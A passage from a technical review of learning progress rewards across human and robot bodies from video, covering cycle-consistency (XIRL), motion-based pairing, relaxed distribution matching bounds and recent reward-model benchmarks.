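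Differences in pace do little harm. If the person reaches for 20 frames and the robot for 60, three robot frames can share each human frame. When those three are matched to the human video and back, all can return to the middle one, so each lands within one frame of where it started. The loss doesn't require each feature value to be equally common in both videos, so it avoids the errors that marginal matching forces.

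The trained encoder then supplies the reward, which rises as a frame's features get closer to a goal point. That point is the average of the features of the videos' last frames. Zakka and colleagues set the scaling constant κ to the average distance between the first frames' features and the goal, which keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning.

### Reversing one body leaves the loss unchanged

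The cycle loss has the same value for a correct pairing and a reversed one. This follows from the published formula but is not a result in the XIRL paper. For any encoder, we can build a second one that keeps the human features the same but reverses the order of the features in each robot video. In a robot video of L frames, the second encoder gives frame t the features that the first gave frame L + 1 − t.

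- **Trips that start in a human video** pass through a weighted average of the robot's features. The order of the robot's frames doesn't affect that average, so these trips end where they did before.
- **Trips that start at robot frame t** follow the old trip from frame L + 1 − t. If the old trip ended at μ, the new one ends at L + 1 − μ, so it misses its starting frame by the same distance.

Trips between two robot videos change in the same way as the second kind of trip, so the total loss is exactly the same for both encoders, whether or not they are well trained.

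Reversed progress would distort the reward, though. Suppose the feature equals progress p for the person and 1 − p for the robot, with equally many videos of each. Their last frames have features 1 and 0, so the goal point is the average, 0.5, and both bodies get their highest reward halfway through the task. If the robot was absent from training and the encoder still reversed its progress, the goal point would be 1, and the robot would get its highest reward by never starting the task.

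The content of the images has to determine the direction. In Zakka and colleagues' simulated sweeping task, every body pushes the same three blocks into the same pink zone under the same overhead camera. One network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, processes all the frames. Similar arrangements of blocks therefore probably have similar features from the start, which would favour the correct pairing. Images of a person's kitchen and a robot's laboratory have much less in common.

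Another option is to penalise matches that are in the wrong order. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two penalties on pairs of human and robot videos of the same task, with eight frames sampled from each video. One penalty applies when consecutive human frames match robot frames in backward order. The other grows with the difference between matched frames' relative positions in their videos. That difference averages 0.57 of the video's length when the order is completely reversed, and zero when the frames are matched in order.

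The position penalty also works against some correct pairs. In the cup example, the right match for the moment the cup leaves the table differs in position by 0.4, so visual similarity has to outweigh the penalty. The method still improved the pairing. With one encoder, it found a robot frame at the right stage for 43 of 100 human frames, compared with 22 for an earlier method that aligned whole videos and 14 for the unadapted encoder. On newly collected videos, the figures were 61, 43 and 36. The main experiments used the encoders to train policies and did not compute a reward.

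### Tests on bodies missing from the training videos

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on the sweeping task from their X-MAGICAL benchmark. In each of four experiments, they trained the encoder on videos of three of the four bodies and used its reward to teach the fourth. The policy received the positions of the agent and the blocks, while the reward came from images. They ran five random seeds and used 50 episodes for each evaluation.

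Agents trained with XIRL's reward learned much better than those trained with the other learned rewards. These included rewards from a classifier that recognises final frames, a single-camera version of the time-contrastive method, and a method that pairs frames by time as if all bodies worked at the same rate. XIRL's agents also learned at least as efficiently as those trained with the benchmark's own reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, which stays at zero until the first block arrives.

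The reward must therefore have risen usefully as the new body advanced. But each policy learns only from its own body's rewards, so these experiments don't show that different bodies get equal rewards at equal progress. A body could still learn the task if its rewards covered a narrower range than another body's.

In another experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on real videos of people pushing an object, then used its reward to train a simulated Sawyer arm to do the same. The arm learned more efficiently than with the task's sparse reward alone, or with an earlier method, Reinforcement Learning from Videos, which requires people to label matching frames. The comparison with the earlier method is loose because its results came from the original publication, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a real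 robot.

They also plotted rewards for their five-pen videos. When a bare hand left the pens in the first cup, the final reward was about half that of a complete attempt. This comparison comes closer to testing progress itself, but it covers only a few examples, and the encoder had trained on every type of hand and tool.

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, a more recent test of rewards across bodies, gets its correspondence from appearance. It translates the learner's frames into the expert's domain, then rewards the learner when a video model trained on the expert assigns the translated frames a high likelihood. The translator learns from unpaired recordings of random behaviour. Its objective matches the distribution of translated images to that of real ones and adds a cost that depends on each image and its translation. If that cost measures how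 much the image changes, it favours the pairing that changes images least, which distribution matching alone doesn't do.

The resulting rewards closely followed the true ones on 100 random and expert runs of a running task. In most of the 11 tasks, policies trained on these rewards scored higher than the baselines, which included an adversarial method that hides the domain, although each result averages only three runs. Eight tasks changed the agent's colour and three made its body thicker. Changing the image as little as possible is a good rule for those differences, but it is less reliable for matching a hand to a gripper, where the correct counterpart may look less similar than a wrong one.

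### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL's training videos all end in success. In such videos, progress and elapsed time mostly rise together, and Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that tests on such videos can't show whether a model has learned progress or elapsed time.

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) added failures to the training data by making some actions of successful X-MAGICAL policies random. The training set had 200 videos per body, with an equal number for each count of blocks delivered. They trained on the gripper, long stick and short stick, then taught the medium stick.

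Failed videos break two of XIRL's assumptions. The last frame may not show a finished task, so the average of last frames is a poor goal. Some videos also lack the later states, but the cycle loss still tries to match every frame, so it can pair the end of a failure with the end of a success. Mattson and colleagues removed the first problem by supplying known goal images. XIRL still collapsed, and its policy moved no blocks close to the zone. In one failed attempt, the reward rose sharply although the agent had made no progress on the task.

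They then tried three kinds of feedback:

- **Preferences.** The labels state which of two videos is better, including videos of different bodies. A network scores each frame, and the model turns the two videos' total scores into a probability that one is preferred. Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give the first video a 73 percent chance. Training used 5,000 such labels.
- **Triplets.** The labels rank three videos. The encoder learns to place the best and the second-best close together and the second-best and the worst further apart. The reward is then the distance to the goal, as in XIRL.
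- **Buckets.** Ratings sort the videos into 18 groups of similar quality, and the cycle loss compares only videos in the same group. This requires one rating per video, or about 600 in all.

The table shows how well each reward ranked 400 new videos of the medium stick. Kendall's tau is 1 for perfect agreement with the true ranking and −1 for the exact reverse.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
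|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% |
| Preferences | 0.80 | 85% |
| Triplets | 0.44 | 67% |
| Buckets | 0.52 | 71% |

The policies ranked in a different order. XIRL trained on successful videos was clearly best, and its policies reliably delivered all three blocks. Preferences and buckets came next, with similar results, and triplets did about as badly as the goal classifier. The preference reward was the most accurate at ranking whole videos, but it rose in steps as blocks arrived and gave little guidance in between. Its policies attempted to push as many blocks as possible at once, and the reward provided little incentive to continue after the second block.

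Mattson and colleagues suggest that triplets failed because of the mixed data or the simple distance measure. The triplet loss may also distort progress. Given videos with three, one and no blocks delivered, it pulls the three-block and one-block videos together and pushes the one-block and no-block videos apart, although one block is closer to none than to three. Repeating this for every ranking compresses the scale near the finish, so the last blocks add little to the reward.

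A weakness of buckets is that no term in the loss connects one bucket to another, so the method relies on the shared encoder to keep their scales consistent.

Of the three, only preferences compare bodies directly on a common scale, but the experiment's labels don't quite fit that purpose. A simulated judge compared the average true reward per step, because the long stick has only 50 steps and the other bodies have 100. The published formula, however, adds up the network's scores across each video. The judge would prefer a 50-step video averaging 0.6 to a 100-step video averaging 0.5, even though the first totals 30 and the second 50. Unless the software samples the same number of frames from each video, fitting such labels pushes the network to score the long stick higher at equal progress.

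All the feedback came from the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would work if people made mistakes or disagreed. At a much larger scale, Liang and colleagues used comparisons between whole recordings to train Robometer and tested it on tasks and bodies it had not seen. In one of their examples, a competing model kept reporting high progress during a failed attempt, and only Robometer recognised a successful attempt as a success.

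### Pairing by motion

A hand and a gripper that follow similar paths may be doing the same part of the task. *EgoBridge* uses this idea to train policies on human and robot demonstrations, both of which include recorded motion.

The first obstacle is that the people moved two to three times as fast as the robot. Dynamic time warping compares two paths while allowing a point on either one to match several consecutive points on the other. For example, if a hand's positions over four steps are 0, 2, 4, 4 and a gripper's are 0, 0, 2, 4, comparing them step by step gives squared differences of 0, 4, 4 and 0. With warping, the hand's 0 matches both of the gripper's 0s, the 2s match, and both of the hand's 4s match the gripper's 4, so the total difference is zero.

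In each training batch, *EgoBridge* pairs each robot motion with the closest human motion. Optimal transport then matches the robot's features to the human ones, favoring matches with a small squared distance between features. For the paired motions, this distance is multiplied by a small constant, which makes them likely to be matched. Training then pulls the matched features together. The paper calls this joint alignment because it uses both features and actions, whereas marginal alignment uses features alone.

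The main test was a drawer task, in which the robot had to put a toy into one of 24 drawers and close it. The robot's demonstrations covered three quarters of the drawers, and the human ones covered all of them. The table shows success rates for four versions of the method:

| Alignment | Drawers in the robot's data | Drawers only in the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, pairs from time warping | 47% | 33% |
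| Joint, pairs from step-by-step differences | 14% | 17% |
| Marginal transport | 33% | 17% |
| None (plain co-training) | 22% | 0% |

The results fit the theory. Marginal matching helped, joint matching helped more, and using pairs chosen by a poor measure of motion did worse than no alignment on the familiar drawers. But the researchers ran only 48 trials of each method, two per drawer. The percentages fit 36 trials on familiar drawers and 12 on new ones. If that was the split, joint alignment succeeded 17 times to marginal transport's 12 on familiar drawers and 4 times to 2 on new ones. Gaps that small could easily be chance. Joint alignment's lead over plain co-training, 17 to 8 and 4 to 0, is stronger evidence. For the version with step-by-step differences, the paper's text gives 17 percent on familiar drawers, but its table gives 14.

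Joint alignment also beat plain co-training on two other tasks. Robots trained with joint alignment folded shirts in 72 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent for co-training, and scooped coffee into a new container in a new scene in 27 percent, compared with none. The paper reports no results for marginal alignment on either task.

Unequal stages are still partly a problem for *EgoBridge*, because its transport plan gives every frame in a batch the same weight. With the cup example's proportions, the plan must pair at least 40 percent of the robot's frames with human frames from a different stage, regardless of their motions. Several robot frames may also have the same human frame as their best match, but the plan can't give that frame more than its equal share of the weight.

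When a policy is trained, the robot's recorded actions limit mismatches between task stages, because features that fail to distinguish two stages make those actions harder to predict. A reward trained without progress labels for the robot lacks this check. The experiments measured policies, so they don't show how accurate a reward built on these features would be.

### Checking the pairs themselves

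Liu and Song (2026), in *BATCH*, tested correspondence more directly by labelling the phases of two real tasks and measuring how often a matched human and robot frame came from the same phase. In the container task, the robot repeats a four-phase cycle six or seven times, and the person works about twice as fast as the robot. The cup-and-saucer task has three phases, and the person is 3.4 times as fast.

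Their encoder uses a version of the cycle loss, followed by time warping on the features. The table gives the percentage of matched frames in the same phase, for human videos from the robot's own setting and from new scenes:

| Basis for matching | Container, same setting | Container, new scenes | Cup, same setting | Cup, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-trained features | 69.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
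| Generic image features | 39.4 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
| Positions of hand and gripper | 17.1 | 33.8 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| Cycle-trained features and positions | 43.7 | 54.6 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| Share of time elapsed | 34.9 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |

Cycle training produced accurate pairs in both tasks, which would be unlikely if the encoder had reversed one of the bodies. In the robot's own setting, motion was the best single guide for the cup but the worst for the container, where its 17.1 percent was below the 25 percent expected from random matching with four equally long phases. Engineers therefore need some labelled frames to check whether motion is a safe guide for a particular task.

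Even the best method put about a fifth of the frames in the wrong phase. Matching without time warping reduced agreement from 57.8 to 24.7 percent for the container task in new scenes.

Liu and Song then used the pairs to train policies, and performance fell on both tasks when they substituted random pairs. *DexRoam* (2026) also trained policies, and average success fell from 68.3 to 44.2 percent when the human and robot recordings were not resampled to line up by task progress. Neither experiment trained a reward.

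### All at once or one at a time

Correspondence is hardest to define when bodies use different strategies. In the sweeping task, for example, a gripper that moves the blocks one at a time produces frames with exactly one block in the zone, while the long stick's video may contain no such frame.

The cycle loss still penalizes gripper frames that don't map back to themselves, so each one needs a counterpart in the long stick's video. Training might pair "one block delivered" with "all three blocks a third of the way there". If progress is measured by the distance left to push and all the blocks start equally far away, this pair is correct, because both states have two thirds of the total distance left. But the pair is wrong if progress is the share of blocks delivered, since the first state then scores 1/3 and the second scores zero. The videos don't show which definition the engineers want.

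The gripper's trips back for the next block have no counterpart either. The blocks don't move during these trips, so progress doesn't change under either definition. Mattson and colleagues saw XIRL's reward keep rising while an agent moved away from the zone to fetch more blocks. The rising reward is useful guidance for a learner, although it counts preparation as progress.

Repetition also causes a problem, because a frame of the gripper approaching a block may match several moments in another video, and the soft nearest neighbour averages their features. If the matches have features −1 and 1, the average is 0, which may resemble neither. Liu and Song's version of the loss keeps several candidate matches separate and checks a round trip through each. It also learns to give less weight to frames that have no counterpart. Liu and Song acknowledge that the method may still struggle when strategies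 or the order of actions differ substantially.

Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, matched short clips instead of single frames. They studied demonstrators who use two hands or do several tasks at once, and expected cycle-consistency to be inaccurate in these cases because many robot frames may correspond to one human frame. Their method divides a robot video into clips and uses optimal transport to find, for each clip, the human clip whose frames are closest overall. It then trains a policy to follow either the robot video or the matching human clips. Task success was more than 50 percent higher than with earlier methods.

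Transport between clips has the same equal-weight problem as in *EgoBridge*, but the problem matters less here because the distance only has to rank the candidates. Transport also ignores the order of frames, so opening a door and closing it could look identical. Kedia and colleagues compute each frame's features from eight neighbouring images, which can reveal the direction of motion.

A policy can use clips matched in this way because it only needs the match to identify the next job, but a progress reward needs more detail. Two clips of pens going into a cup may match correctly as a whole, but if the person dropped in all five pens at once, the match doesn't determine what reward the robot should get after its second pen.

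## When does matching feature distributions help?

Matching feature distributions can transfer a reward to a new robot body if both bodies spend similar shares of their time at each stage and the encoder pairs the right states. Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound on target error that shows why matching needs both conditions.

### A sufficient condition

Take a yes-or-no question such as "Has the cup left the table?" Let f_S(z) be the probability that the answer is yes for a frame of the person with features z, and let f_T(z) be the same probability for the robot. These are the two domains' labelling functions. If d is the distance between the feature distributions, every predictor h satisfies

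ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

where E_S and E_T are averages over the person's frames and the robot's frames. The published theorem uses a distance that considers only certain events. With total variation distance, the proof takes two steps:

1. On the robot's frames, the average gap between h and f_T is at most the gap between h and f_S plus the gap between f_S and f_T.
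2. The average gap between h and f_S is at most d larger on the robot's frames than on the person's, where it equals the source error.

Taking the steps in the opposite order averages |f_S − f_T| over the person's frames instead, so the bound can use the smaller average. For example, if the source error is 5 percent, d is 0.05 and the labelling functions differ by 0.03 on average, the robot's error is at most 13 percent.

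Matching works if d is zero and the labelling functions are identical, because the robot's error then can't exceed the person's. Both conditions can hold only if there is no label shift. If every feature value is equally common in both domains and implies the same chance of a yes, then yes must be equally common in both. In the cup example, the share of yes answers differs by 0.40, so perfect matching makes the third term at least 0.40.

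The labelling functions must also agree on the features the encoder learns. Zhao and colleagues note that the third term vanishes under covariate shift, where the same input has the same label in both domains. Raw video of hands and grippers meets that condition almost automatically, because no frame could belong to both domains, so one rule can label them all. The encoder can still match hand and gripper frames from different stages of the task, and the labelling functions then disagree on the shared features.

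When the features determine the answer, the third term is a cross-domain error, such as the error of the robot's labelling function on the person's frames. Engineers with a few labelled robot frames can therefore check for this error by fitting a small predictor to the robot's labelled features and testing it on the person's. If the predictor works well for the robot but badly for the person, the encoder has probably paired the wrong states.

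### Matching less than fully

When the progress distributions differ, some difference between the feature distributions has to remain. Engineers can preserve some by stopping training early or giving the discriminator's loss a small weight. Early stopping would have helped in Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, but choosing when to stop requires target labels. A small weight doesn't control which difference remains. In the cup example, a remaining distance of 0.40 could reflect the robot's longer reaching stage or just the colour of its gripper.

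Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, replaced equality with a one-sided limit. If p_S(z) and p_T(z) are the densities of feature value z in the source and target, their condition is

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

Setting β to zero gives exact matching. A larger β lets the robot's frames concentrate on feature values that are less common for the person. The person's frames may also have features that the robot's frames never have, but not the reverse.

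If the labelling functions agree, this limit ensures that the difference between the feature distributions adds at most β · ε_S to the target error, which is zero for a predictor that makes no errors on the person's data.

In the cup example, the robot spends three times as large a share of its frames reaching as the person does, so correct pairing requires a β of at least 2. With a smaller β, some of the robot's reaching frames must take the features of a later stage. If the predictor is perfect on the person, the results are:

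| β | Most robot frames that can have reaching features | Lowest possible error on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 0 |

When the predictor is imperfect, a large β can increase its error on the robot. With β at 2, a source error of 5 percent becomes 15 percent on the robot if all the errors are on reaching frames.

One version of the method uses the discriminator to rank each batch of source frames by how much they resemble target frames, and matches only the top 1/(1 + β). With β at 2, it would keep a third of the person's frames. Out of every 100, it would ideally keep all 20 reaching frames, 10 carrying frames and about 3 placed frames, which gives the robot's mix of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Engineers would need a safe value for β but would not need to know those percentages.

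Wu and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST and USPS digits. The source contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and the target contained either all ten or only half of them. The table shows accuracy on the target, in percent, with β at 4 for the sorting version:

| Transfer and target digits | No adaptation | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS, all digits | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
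| MNIST to USPS, 0 to 4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS, 5 to 9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| USPS to MNIST, all digits | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS to MNIST, 0 to 4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST, 5 to 9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

Without label shift, exact matching raised accuracy by 12 and 33 points. With label shift, it lowered accuracy in three of four tests, while relaxed matching was the most accurate of the three methods in all four. The tests used image classifiers, so they show when matching helps a predictor but not how a policy would respond to the resulting reward.

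### What the relaxed limit still allows

Relaxing the matching requirement removes the forced error but doesn't ensure the correct pairing. With β at 2, the encoder that swaps the robot's reaching and placed frames also satisfies the limit, because it gives placed features to 60 percent of the robot's frames, exactly three times the person's 20 percent.

Relaxed matching also allows a failure that exact matching would prevent. An encoder could give carrying features to every robot frame, because carrying makes up 60 percent of the person's frames and the ratio of 100 to 60 is well under the limit of 3. With the stages scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the robot would then receive 0.5 whatever it did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong alignments can satisfy their objective and describe guaranteeing the right one as an open problem for adversarial methods in general.

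Their main theorem rules out wrong pairings under further assumptions. The encoder must not move similar frames far apart, and a gap must separate the features of the person's "yes" frames from those of the "no" frames. Suppose a chain of robot frames with the same label, each only slightly different from the last, leads to a frame that could also have come from the person's videos. The encoder can't carry the chain across the gap, so every frame in it gets the right label. When the assumptions hold only approximately, the bound is

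ε_T ≤ (1 + β)ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

Here δ₁ is the share of robot frames whose features break the ratio limit, δ₂ is the share of the person's frames outside the two separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of robot frames without a suitable chain. If β is 2, the source error is 2 percent, δ₁ and δ₂ are each 1 percent, and δ₃ is 5 percent, then the robot's error is at most 20 percent.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the chain with a source domain of small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target domain of medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized animals connect the two. Hands and metal grippers have no such overlap, so δ₃ would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Footage of a person using a hand-held gripper might supply some of the missing links, but this is a conjecture.

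### Adding labels, reconstruction and time

Matching marginal feature distributions gave modest gains over plain co-training in *EgoBridge*'s drawer task, and domain confusion improved some scores in tests of DisentanGAIL. Several systems get more from matching by combining it with other evidence about which states correspond.

Tanwani (2020), in *DIRL*, used a few target labels for a robot that picks objects off the floor and sorts them into bins. The object recogniser learned from 20,000 simulated images and 127 labelled real ones. One discriminator matched the overall feature distributions, and a separate discriminator for each class matched the features within it. Another loss pulled examples of the same class together and pushed different classes apart. Accuracy on real images was:

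| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 26.8% |
| Real images only | 85.9% |
| Both, without matching | 70.6% |
| Marginal matching | 84.4% |
| Full method | 91.0% |

Marginal matching recovered most of the performance lost by mixing the two kinds of image, but it did not beat training on the real images alone. The full method beat real-only training by 5.1 points, so most of the rise from 26.8 to 91.0 percent came from having real labels.

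Tanwani also found that the benefit of matching within classes depended on the size of the gap between source and target data. With ten labelled target examples per class, marginal matching reached 92.3 percent accuracy from MNIST to USPS, close to the full method's 95.1 percent. From MNIST to SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, marginal matching reached only 40.5 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for the full method. A robot reward could match features within task stages instead of classes, but these experiments measured recognition and grasping, not progress.

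For imitation from images, Choi and colleagues added reconstruction because removing domain information was unsatisfactory when the domains differed greatly. Kim and colleagues compared that method with their own, which also matches single frames and uses time labels, on 14 transfers between simulated bodies. Five of the average returns appear below, and higher is better:

| Transfer | Kim and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | DisentanGAIL |
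|---|---|---|---|
| Three-jointed arm to two-jointed arm | −3.33 | −3.16 | −6.43 |
| Pendulum to pole on a cart | 739.5 | 528.5 | 1.7 |
| Walker to cheetah | 4.54 | 2.78 | 0.06 |
| Cheetah to walker | 2.84 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Hopper to walker | 2.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The two newer methods did about equally well when the arm lost a joint. Their results differed when the body moved differently, and the method with per-frame matching and time labels had the higher average in 12 of the 14 transfers. Kim and colleagues varied the balance between single frames and sequences in two transfers, and equal weights worked best.

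The choice of data may also have helped. The source set combined expert and random behaviour, and the target set combined the learner's attempts with random behaviour. If half of each set is random and random behaviour makes equal progress in both bodies, the distance between the two sets' progress distributions is half the distance between the expert's and the learner's. For the untrained cup robot described earlier, both this distance and the joint error that perfect matching forces would fall from 0.78 to 0.39.

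These returns measure how well the learner performed. Kim and colleagues also showed that nearest neighbours in feature space had similar poses and positions, which is some evidence of correspondence. But they did not test whether two bodies received the same reward when they had made the same progress.

Outside robotics, DIAL (2025) successfully matches feature distributions in a reward model, whose training includes a domain loss. The model scores text by human preference, so it has no stages of physical progress to pair.

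### Diverse data without a matching loss

Engineers can also omit the discriminator and train on many kinds of video. DVD (2021) learned to predict whether two videos show the same task, so its score is closer to a measure of task success than of progress. PROGRESSOR (2025) learned to estimate progress from the order of frames.

Robometer is a larger example. Liang and colleagues trained it with losses for progress, success and comparisons between videos, none of which penalises features for revealing the body. They tested it on 976 new recordings of six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from training. The table shows how two measures changed as they added kinds of training data:

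| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts too | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time barely changed, but the agreement on rankings doubled. Testing only on successful videos would have missed most of the improvement. In one task on a real robot, practice with Robometer's reward also raised a policy's success rate from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes.

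None of this establishes a common scale of progress, because Robometer labels successful demonstrations by elapsed time, which can differ between bodies at the same point in the task. Adding more bodies can't correct that difference if their labels contain it too.

Diverse training can also bring features together without a loss that demands it. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied policies that turn images and instructions into actions. They first trained a policy on data from many robots, then fine-tuned it on equal parts of robot data and human video. The human recordings, three to five hours per task, showed something that was missing from the robot data:

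| Task | What only the human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that human video helped more as the earlier robot training became more diverse. Policies trained without human video stopped improving on the egg task after about 60 percent of the robot data, while policies trained with it kept improving. In two-dimensional maps of the features, the human and robot data were separate without the earlier training and overlapped more as that training became more diverse.

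The overlap shows a form of marginal matching and accompanied better transfer, but it can't show whether each human frame lies near the right robot frame. The fine-tuning data gave stronger evidence of correspondence because both the human and robot recordings had action labels and descriptions of the current subtask. Kareer and colleagues also put the two sets of actions into a roughly common format by treating part of the hand as the end of a robot arm. Their scores measure policy performance, so they are evidence of shared skills but not of a shared reward.

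### Do current rewards share a scale?

Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that a progress model should preserve its meaning when the embodiment changes. Current benchmarks test only part of that requirement. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested reward models on 35 two-armed tasks, using both a standard robot and a different one. The models received no extra training for the second robot. Each cell shows the score on the standard robot followed by the score on the other, with 100 as the maximum:

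| Model | Successful runs score above failed ones | Scores rise during successful runs | Scores use history when scenes recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, trained to grade partial outcomes | 90.0 / 91.5 | 94.2 / 93.4 | 90.5 / 81.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model | 90.4 / 90.3 | 98.5 / 98.6 | 89.8 / 78.0 |
| Robometer | 81.3 / 85.4 | 86.1 / 86.8 | 2.4 / −7.6 |

The models judged success and the order of progress almost as well after the change of body. They did worse when similar scenes recurred at different points in the task and telling them apart required the earlier frames.

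All three measures depend only on rankings within a single run or among runs of the same task by the same robot. If a model halved every score for the second robot, the measures would not change. That robot could still learn from the halved rewards, but a score of 0.5 would mean the task was half done for one robot and finished for the other.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) prompts models to score physical completion on a consistent scale from 0 to 100. Its test of direction checks whether progress rises or falls over 17,381 one-second steps, so a model could get every direction right and still use a different scale for each robot body. Only 1,702 of the steps are falls, which means a model that always predicted a rise would be right 90 percent of the time. The paper therefore reports a score that gives rises and falls equal weight. Using larger models in the same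 series changed that score by between −0.007 and +0.027, so size alone made little difference.

The annotations in *RoboValue* would allow a more direct test. Liu and colleagues marked the start and end of every subtask in both robots' successful test runs. Researchers could average a model's scores at each of these points, separately for each robot, and compare the averages wherever the robots had completed the same subtasks.
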